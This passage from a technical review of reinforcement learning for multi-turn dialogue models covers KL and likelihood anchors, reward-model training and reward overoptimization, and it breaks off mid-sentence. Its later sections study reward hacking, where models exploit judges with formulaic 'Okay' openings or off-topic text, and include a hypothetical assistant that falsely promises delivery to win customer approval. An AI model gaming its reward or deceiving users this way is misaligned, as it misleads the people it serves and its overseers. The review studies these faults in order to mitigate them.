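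Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, over four rounds of 400 conversations. The table shows the average discounted reward on new cases. Single-turn GRPO did not count any reward after the current turn.

| Negotiation | Before training | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling second-hand goods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
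| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing on a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Averaged over the six tasks, single-turn training achieved about 60% of IterPO's gain. Planning ahead mattered most when there were several things to trade, except when dividing camping supplies. On that task, a method that learned from whether conversations ended in agreement scored 0.54.

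The discount favours quick deals, and IterPO did shorten the negotiations, but the deals themselves also improved in all six tasks. In two of them, the model learned to give way on lower-priority issues in return for gains on higher-priority ones, a strategy nobody had programmed into the reward.

IterPO's main practical advantage is that it needs no simulator while it updates the model. But the researchers used another copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the other speaker whenever they collected conversations, so the method has not yet been shown to work with people.

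It also assumes that the value function is accurate for replies the new model might prefer. The logs contain only what the old model wrote. If the old model never offered a refund, the predicted value of a refund is a guess, and GRPO may favour the refund because the guess is too high. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied replies, for example by changing the assistant's tone at random. The recorded rewards would then need a correction, because they would describe the varied assistant rather than the model being improved. Finally, the starting model has to succeed sometimes, because every target is zero if every negotiation fails.

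### Keeping the ability to answer in one turn

Training a model for conversations could make it worse at answering a complete question straight away. Chen and colleagues designed a method that uses the ability to answer complete questions to improve conversations. They observed that models often repeat their earlier reasoning even after a user adds or corrects information. In one example, a user asks what a course of physical therapy costs and supplies the details over several turns. The model invents an insurance policy that covers 80% of the cost. When the user gives the hourly price in a later turn, the model still applies the invented coverage and answers $600 instead of $3,000.

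Chen and colleagues call this contextual inertia, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. GPT-4o traced more than 70% of wrong final answers to earlier replies. The models could usually solve the same problems when given all the information in one message.

Their method, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors, trains the last reply of such conversations with GRPO. The reward is $R_v+\alpha R_s$, where $R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The anchor is

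$$R_s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid i_{\mathrm{full}},x_{<t})\right)^{1/T}.$$

Here $i_{\mathrm{full}}$ is a single message that contains all the user's information, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. $R_s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model would give to the reply's tokens if it saw only this message, which is the reciprocal of the reply's perplexity. The message doesn't mention insurance, so a reply that subtracts 80% for it gets a low score.

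With eight sampled replies per problem, $\alpha$ is 1/8, so the anchor can add at most 0.125 and a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Unusually, likelihood and a conversation-level goal support each other here, because the anchor measures likelihood in a context without the misleading history.

When Qwen2.5-7B received maths problems piece by piece, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 80.3% with plain GRPO and to 85.7% with the anchor. When the user corrected false information, plain GRPO scored slightly higher (83.6% against 82.2%). Averaged over the maths and coding tests, the anchor improved on plain GRPO for all four models Chen and colleagues compared.

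Across seven tests, the relative change in accuracy on complete maths questions ranged from −0.9% to +3.3%, so there was little sign that the training harmed accuracy. But in the separate comparison with CollabLLM, which used Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on these questions fell from 78.2% to 75.4%, a slightly larger drop than with CollabLLM. Accuracy on complete coding questions rose from 32.0% to 34.3%, even though the training used only maths.

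The method doesn't teach a model to ask for missing information. It also assumes that the original model can solve the problem once it has all the facts. In open conversation, there may be no single message that contains everything the user wants.

### Teaching a reward model to read several turns

Several of these methods rely on a reward model that can judge a whole conversation, but the usual training data are poorly suited to training one. In most datasets of human preferences, the two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply, so a reward model trained on them may learn to score that reply and largely ignore the rest.

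*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro continued the opening of an existing conversation twice, playing both the user and the assistant, for up to five turns. In one continuation, the assistant answered normally. In the other, it rewrote each of the user's requests as a related but different one and answered that instead. For example, a user who asked how to return a parcel might get good advice on how to send one. The simulated user then reacted to this answer, so the two conversations diverged. The first continuation is treated as the better one without a person having to compare them.

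They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model with the same loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and let the reward model choose one. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Learning from longer conversations didn't make the model worse at judging short ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mostly of single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

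The same Gemini model wrote the extra training data and judged the final conversations, which may have favoured the new reward model. Li and colleagues also didn't compare that reward model with one trained on 31,000 extra ordinary pairs, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data.

A more basic problem is that the worse conversations contain a fault in every turn. A reward model can detect an answer to the wrong question from one request and its reply, so it doesn't have to learn to detect contradictions between turns or repeated requests for the same order number. Training it to detect those would require pairs of conversations whose replies look equally good individually and differ only in how they fit together, like the two questions in the one-question example.

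## Balancing the conversation-level goal against likelihood

Every reward for a whole conversation has gaps, whether it comes from a formula, a judge or a reward model, so developers usually add a term that keeps the model close to ordinary text. Paulus and colleagues used the NLL of recorded summaries, while Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. These two terms penalise different mistakes.

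### Two anchors

Let $q$ be the distribution of recorded conversations, $p_0$ the reference model and $p$ the model in training. The KL divergence of one distribution $a$ from another, $b$, is

$$D(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_\tau a(\tau)\log\frac{a(\tau)}{b(\tau)}.$$

The sum weights each conversation by its probability under $a$, so the order of the arguments matters. The average NLL on recorded conversations equals the forward KL, $D(q\|p)$, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The forward KL is large when the model gives low probability to conversations that people had. The KL penalty is the reverse KL, $D(p\|p_0)$, which is large when the model writes conversations that the reference model finds improbable.

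In the one-question example, a model that always asks its question in the first turn gives probability zero to half of the recorded conversations, so its NLL is infinite. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves the general result that the forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for anything in the data approaches zero. But if the reference model fits the data perfectly, the reverse KL is only ln 2 = 0.693 nats, because the reference model could have written everything this model writes. Even a model that kept only a hundredth of the reference model's conversations, by probability, would have a reverse KL of ln 100 = 4.6 nats.

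NLL has the opposite weakness. Suppose a tenth of the model's conversations turn into gibberish that never occurs in the data, and the rest stay in their old proportions. Every recorded conversation becomes 10% less probable, so the NLL rises by −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats per conversation, however bad the gibberish is. If the reference model gives all that gibberish a total probability of $10^{-20}$, the reverse KL is 4.3 nats, and it would be higher for less probable text. A KL penalty therefore discourages nonsense more strongly than an NLL term does, but it does less to prevent the model from becoming repetitive.

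*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured forward and reverse KL while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a KL penalty. Raising the penalty's weight sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, so the model was still losing much of the reference model's range of outputs.

Protecting that range isn't always worthwhile. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one on maths problems, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's answers too random. Variety matters more in conversation, where many different replies can be good.

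### What a mixing weight means

Paulus and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.9984, which is 624 times the weight they gave NLL. The weight also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses, so the reward was not necessarily 624 times as important.

The NLL term multiplies the log-probability of a recorded summary by 1, while the reward term multiplies the log-probability of a sampled summary by the difference between two ROUGE scores. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and typically differ by 0.05, the effective ratio of the reward term's weight to the NLL term's drops from 624 to about 31. The differences can also be positive or negative, so their effects partly cancel, whereas the NLL term always pushes the model towards the recorded summary.

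The weight depends on the units of the reward. With ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 100, a weight of 0.862 gives the same balance as 0.9984 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with a fixed weight, the balance can shift during training, because the reward term nearly vanishes when the sampled and greedy summaries score about the same.

The weight $\beta$ on a KL penalty is just as hard to interpret. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used values from 5 to 500, far above the usual range, because its reward was a squared error with large values. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so the effective weight on the original reward scale is $\beta$ times that standard deviation. The rewards for the four parcel conversations had a standard deviation of 0.5, so a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.02. If the rewards were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, it would act like 0.0002.

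Length matters too. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives once, at the end, while the penalty applies to every token:

$$\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(x_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t})\right].$$

Suppose the model has moved an average of 0.01 nats per token from the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.04. The total penalty is 0.04 for a 100-token reply and 0.8 for a conversation in which the model writes 2,000 tokens. If success earns a reward of 1 in both cases, the penalty is trivial for the reply but cancels most of the reward for the conversation. A developer who moves from single replies to whole conversations therefore has to choose $\beta$ again.

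### The best model under a KL penalty

Suppose one could choose any distribution $p$ over conversations. The goal is to maximise

$$J(p)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)R(\tau)-\beta D(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

The best $p$ turns out to be the distribution that DRIFT trains towards:

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels $p_0$ and leaves

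$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta D(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this identity, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for whole trajectories.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. It argues that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward, because without it the best model puts all its probability on whatever scores highest. A model that could write nothing else would be undesirable even if that text really were the best.

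A model might produce three kinds of conversation: flat ones with a reward of 0, lively ones with a reward of 1, and off-topic ones that get a reward of 2 by exploiting a flaw in the judge. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies their original probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 by 1, $e$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.219, gives the new probabilities.

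| Model | Flat | Lively | Off-topic | Average reward | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 |

At $\beta=1$, lively conversations become more than twice as common, and off-topic ones are still rare. At $\beta=0.25$, off-topic conversations predominate, even though the average reward is very high.

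The penalty limits how far a flawed reward can move the model, but it doesn't fix the reward. With the original judge, the share of lively conversations peaks at 32% when $\beta$ is about 0.44, and 34% of conversations are off-topic at that value. If the developer corrected the judge so that off-topic conversations scored 0, $\beta=0.25$ would make 84% of conversations lively and only 0.2% off-topic.

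An NLL anchor would give a different result. Suppose the recorded conversations have the same shares as the original model, and the developer maximises the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the NLL. The best model then gives each kind the probability $\lambda q/(\mu-R)$, where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda=1$, about 45% of conversations are flat, 9% lively and 47% off-topic. The NLL term preserves many of the flat conversations because they are common in the data, but it does little to limit the increase in off-topic ones.

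The formula for $p^*$ also assumes that the developer can choose the probability of the user's words. If the user is unpredictable, the best model instead multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ averages over the user's possible responses. For the last reply in a conversation, $Q$ is the reply's average reward. In the earlier example, the model chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and an even chance of 1 or 0. With $\beta=0.1$ and both replies equally likely at first, the best model makes the safe choice 73% of the time, whereas a model trained by weighting whole conversations, as DRIFT does, would gamble 96% of the time.

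Real training may also stop far from the optimum. With $\beta=0.02$, one point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by $e^{50}$, which could in principle make an extremely improbable reply common. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a whole reply can have such a small probability that it may never appear in the samples used for training. How long the developer trains can therefore matter as much as $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that an explicit KL penalty yields no more true reward than stopping early at the same KL.

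### Adding ordinary text to reward training

One early approach was to switch gradually from likelihood to reward. Ranzato and colleagues first trained with NLL, then applied the policy gradient to the last few tokens of each sequence and extended it backwards until it covered the whole sequence. This gives the policy gradient sensible text to start from. But after the switch, the loss no longer includes likelihood, so the optimum is the same as if the developer had used only the reward from the beginning.

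Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, kept both anchors throughout the reward training of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(h,x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid h)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right],$$

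where $h$ is a customer's prompt, $x$ is the model's reply and $r$ is a reward model's score. They set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8.

Ouyang and colleagues added the last term because reward training had made the model worse at standard language tests. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reward and KL penalty | With pretraining text added |
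|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, the SQuADv2 score rose from 43.7 to 59.9, still below GPT-3's 64.3.

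A stronger KL penalty didn't have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term. The scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. This is probably because the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts resemble a reading test, so the model could get worse at such tests without a large penalty. The pretraining text covers a much wider range. The experiment therefore changed both the direction of the KL and the text used to measure it, and the text may have mattered more.

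On customers' requests, human raters liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining text. But on questions that invite common misconceptions, adding that text lowered the share of true answers from 75.5% to 71.2%, perhaps because pretraining text contains those misconceptions. GPT-3 scored 28.4% on the same questions.

The KL penalty was still needed alongside the NLL term on pretraining text. Human ratings were poor at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. These experiments covered only single replies, so they don't show how well the same mixture would preserve fluency over a long conversation.

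### Setting a target for the average

A reward normally tells the model to do as much as possible of something. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, instead set targets for averages over many outputs. They looked for the distribution that meets the targets with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. It has the same exponential form as before:

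$$p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is the feature and $\lambda$ is the number that makes its average hit the target.

In one experiment, a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and the target was 50%. Reaching the target requires making every biography of a woman 12.5 times as likely relative to every biography of a man, so $\lambda$ is ln 12.5 = 2.53. The relative probabilities of any two biographies of women stay the same. A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with a KL penalty of $\beta=1/2.53=0.40$, has the same optimum. A fixed reward can therefore produce a moderate share, but only if the developer finds the right $\beta$. Khalifa and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ directly from samples of the original model.

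They then trained a model to imitate this distribution with a weighted form of NLL. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, well short of the target. When they set four targets at once, the share about scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and the share about artists rose from about 10% to 32%, against a target of 40% for each. The share about sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to the target of 10%.

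Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with PPO and a KL penalty on features that every output should have, such as very positive sentiment. PPO scored slightly higher on the features, but its outputs were much less varied. In 10,000 samples from one PPO model, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times, and another sentence appeared 3,560 times. Under the formula for $p^*$, sentences with the same reward should keep their original relative probabilities, so this repetition shows that PPO had failed to find the optimum of its own objective.

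The coin-toss model already asks one question on average, so setting that average as the target wouldn't change it. The developer would need to use the feature "asks exactly one question" and set its target to 100%. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test their method on dialogue.

### Weaker penalties since 2025

Many recent training recipes use a very small KL penalty or none. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes how the KL coefficient $\beta$ in GRPO fell from 0.04 to 0.001 and then, in several cases, to zero. One reason is that a program can check the answer to a maths problem, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), a prominent variant of GRPO, omits the KL term. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that moving away from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning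 training. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, also dropped the penalty, partly to avoid keeping a second model in memory. In the maths experiments of *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a coefficient of 0.0001 worked better than 0.001.

Dropping the penalty can hurt a model even when the reward is reliable. *APO* (2025) reports that when a model that handles images and text was trained without the penalty, its reasoning improved faster at first but later got worse. The model also did worse on general tests than one trained with the penalty.

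Huang and colleagues found that penalties of 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed a decline on unseen maths problems, while a penalty of 1 prevented the decline but stopped the model from improving. They removed the penalty and instead included a correct answer from the reference model in every group of samples. Because this answer has a positive advantage, training raises its likelihood, much as NLL would. With this change and some adjustments to the GRPO formula, the model kept improving for longer. In dialogue, each group could include a successful conversation from the reference model, if there were a reliable way to tell which conversations succeeded.

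Another approach periodically replaces the reference model with the current model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses methods that do this after every round of training. Resetting lets the model move further from the original reference model, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ again. In the example with three kinds of conversation, four complete rounds at $\beta=1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.25$. 84% of conversations end up off-topic, even though each round changes the model only a little.

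Weak penalties are harder to justify in open conversation, where the reward usually comes from a learned model or a judge. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply at low values of $\beta$ with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but a 70-billion-parameter one was more robust. *SuperHF* (2023) describes an assistant trained without a penalty. When asked how an ice cream machine works, it replied that the conversation violated community standards, and it gave nearly the same answer to almost every hostile test question.

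When no correct answers are available, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* recommends starting with a small KL penalty, such as $\beta = 0.05$, and then tuning $\beta$ by having a judge assess accuracy on separate examples. The training reward can't guide this choice because it keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. Warning signs include shorter answers, less varied wording and a rapidly growing KL.

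### Likelihood against a judge's score

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared likelihood training with reward training on the same conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next turn in DailyDialog conversations, using four objectives:

- NLL on the recorded reply;
- a judge's reward, with the model replying immediately;
- the same reward, with the model reasoning before it replied;
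- the likelihood of the recorded reply after the model had reasoned.

The judge was another copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model. It gave each reply up to one point for matching the recorded reply's meaning and up to one point for including all the recorded reply's information.

The fourth objective treats the reasoning $z$ as a hidden step between the history $h$ and the recorded reply $x$. It maximises

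$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x\mid h,z)\right],$$

which is never higher than the log-probability of the reply averaged over all possible reasoning. The gradient has two parts. One is ordinary NLL on the recorded reply, given the reasoning. The other is a policy gradient on the reasoning, with the reply's log-probability as the reward. Reasoning becomes more likely if it helps to predict what the person said.

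The table gives the average log-probability of recorded replies, apparently per token, and how often two human judges preferred the model's reply to the recorded one. A score of 50% would mean the judges had no overall preference.

| Training | Log-probability | Preferred to the recorded reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| NLL | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
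| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Likelihood training improved both measures. With 100 examples per model, the difference in human preference between its two versions is too small to be reliable. Training on the judge's reward made both measures worse, even though the reward rose to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The models learned to write long, overly accommodating replies. Some put several possible replies in parentheses, which makes it easier to include whatever the recorded reply said. Adding a reward for suitable length led the models to exploit the reward in other ways.

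The size of the drop in likelihood was a poor predictor of how much the replies worsened. Without reasoning, the judge-trained model lost only 0.84 nats per token, but its replies never won a comparison. In earlier work by Mesgar and colleagues, a much smaller drop of 0.06 nats came with slightly better ratings.

These results don't show that a judge's reward would fail with a proper anchor, because Gandhi and colleagues didn't test a stronger KL penalty on the judge-trained models or combine the judge's reward with NLL. They give the KL coefficient for these models as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. Even at 0.01, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for moving 100 nats from the reference model. The judge was also weak, and the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. By contrast, the version that combined likelihood with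 reasoning, whose reward already measured how well it predicted human text, needed no KL penalty and became unstable with a strong one.

Likelihood also suits the task, because the aim was to reply as a person would. That aim would be less useful to a company that wants its support assistant to ask fewer questions than its human agents did.

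## When the score rises and the conversation gets worse

Gandhi and colleagues' models received rising scores from a judge for replies that people never preferred. A mismatch like this can have three causes. Suppose a company trains an assistant to help customers whose parcels are late. The judge may score something harmless too highly, such as a polite opening, until every reply contains it. The simulated customer may accept any confident explanation, so the assistant never learns to look up the order. Or the assistant may falsely tell real customers that the parcel will come tomorrow and get a thumbs-up before they find out. That rating correctly records how the customer felt, but the customer felt that way because of a false belief the assistant gave them.

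### A judge with faults

Stiennon and colleagues had found that people's opinion of summaries fell as training against a reward model continued. Human ratings are too expensive to measure this change throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of replies, and its choices were used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write replies that a small reward model would score highly, and scored those replies with the gold model. The experiments covered only single replies to instructions.

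The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under policy gradient training followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The score is back where it started at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. In terms of KL, the whole gain has gone once the model has moved $e^2\approx7.4$ times as far as the best point.

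Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the peak was higher and came later. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

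Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after answers have become too long. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any apparent improvement is real, so quality still rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

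### Counselling replies that begin with "Okay"

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write a counsellor's next reply, using 10,000 samples of recorded conversations. Their reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. Their outside measure was MindEval, a benchmark in which the trained model holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

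The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Over the same period, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

One such reply is fine on its own, and the reward model may score it only slightly higher than the alternatives, but a slight difference is enough to make these replies common. At the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$, an extra reward of 0.2 makes an opening $e^4\approx55$ times as likely relative to the others, which would take it from 1% of replies to 36%.

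The table shows the decline by criterion. The "end" columns give averages over steps 150 to 200, and the last column lists the penalties that Baldo and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| MindEval criterion | Reward model only, peak | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
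| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic language | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Half of the overall decline came from the language criterion, while clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12. In one example, a client under stress says that praying is all they can do. The model trained on the reward alone begins with "Okay, I hear you", repeats the client's worries, and asks whether they would like to talk about something else or keep going. The version with penalties asks what the client prays for when they think of their grandfather.

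The remedy, called Dynalize, changes the reward while training is under way.

1. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies, together with their scores and a note of which ones training is reinforcing.
2. It describes at most one new fault that the high-scoring replies share, such as asking several questions at once.
3. A judge checks every new reply for all the faults on the list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one it finds.
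4. A fault comes off the list once no reply in a step shows it.

With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. The reward model's score ended slightly lower than without them, at 0.92 instead of 1.00. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have achieved some of this benefit without the penalties, with a MindEval score of 3.69, but a developer would need an outside measure to know when to stop.

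The same language model wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations. Both rated the version with penalties higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from the original judge. This checks for bias from the judge but not from the simulated patients, and no psychologist read the results.

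The problem also occurs outside counselling. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories, the outside score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

### Why retraining the judge once didn't help

To teach the reward model about the faults, Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new pairs from the training replies, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed faults with a reply that had at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 examples, trained a new reward model, and restarted training. The MindEval score rose and fell as before, and most of the faults were new. The retrained model over-explained the evidence for its suggestions, for example, or signed off with a single curt word.

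Accuracy on held-out preferences was almost the same for the old reward model (78.5%) and the new one (78.6%), so it could not be used to detect the problem. The test pairs contain ordinary replies, but training favors the unusual replies that the reward model scores incorrectly.

Repeated retraining has a better justification. Suppose a model moves a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the final gold score is

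$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

The extra term, $d\,b\log k$, is the benefit of keeping the judge up to date. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Dynalize does not retrain the reward model, but it follows a similar idea by changing its list of penalties along with the replies.

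### Several replies, one average

The counselling model had so far written only one reply to each recorded conversation. Longer exchanges might reveal its repetitive habits, since a reward model given three earlier replies beginning with "Okay" could score the fourth lower. Baldo and colleagues tested this by having another language model play the patient while the counselling model wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and every token of the counselling model's replies got the same advantage, computed from the average of these scores.

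Again, the reward rose while the MindEval score improved and then declined. Some of the same faults appeared, including stacked questions and questions that offer two interpretations to choose from. Adding the penalties kept the MindEval score high.

So letting a model continue its own conversations removes exposure bias across turns but does not correct a faulty judge. The experiment provides less evidence about rewards for whole conversations, because an average of reply scores is a narrow measure of a conversation. Suppose three replies score 1.2 each and a fourth, which dismisses the client's main worry, scores 0.2. The average is 0.95, higher than that of a conversation with four sound replies at 0.9. A person judging the whole session might well prefer the conversation with four sound replies.

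The average also leaves out how the patient responds to the final reply and whether the session helped. The reward model was trained on preferences between single replies, so it may have had little training in detecting repetition. Baldo and colleagues didn't try a judge that gives the finished conversation a single score, which might be harder to exploit or might have different weaknesses.

### Simulated users who are too easy to please

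A score can also mislead when the judge is sound, if the simulated user behaves unlike a person. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating agent tasks with verifiable results, trained one agent with a simulated user at a low temperature, which makes the user's replies less varied. This agent's training reward rose faster and higher than that of an agent trained with more varied users. Its results stayed high in a test where the model used in training played the user, but with GPT-4.1 as the user, its results rose and then fell. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. The test shows that the agent had adapted to one simulator, but not how well it would serve people, since GPT-4.1 is not a person either.

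Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared two user simulators in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. The assistant was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, which helped users edit documents or solve maths problems. It was rewarded only at the end, either by BLEU against the target document or for a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played the user. They gave one version only a prompt and first fine-tuned the other, which they call calibrated, with NLL on the user's side of existing conversations. The table gives averages over three runs.

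| Training | Document BLEU | Tokens per document conversation | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% |
| Recorded histories | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator lowered document BLEU by six points, even though BLEU was the reward. A fault in the score can't explain this, because training and testing used the same formula. Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators accept bad work and reveal parts of the answer too early. An assistant could score well in training by waiting for the user to supply the text, and do badly with users who reveal less.

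Calibration mattered much less in maths. Both simulators improved accuracy, and the 2.2-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the prompted simulator.

The word "calibrated" is also too strong for this experiment. Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning on human conversations, but a much larger Qwen model played the user in the conversations they used. The small simulator therefore learned to imitate a better simulator rather than human users.

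They also prove a bound on how far a simulator can mislead. Let $\delta_i$ measure how much the simulated user's response at turn $i$ differs in distribution from a real user's, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward per turn. Over $H$ turns, the average total reward with real users differs from that with simulated ones by at most

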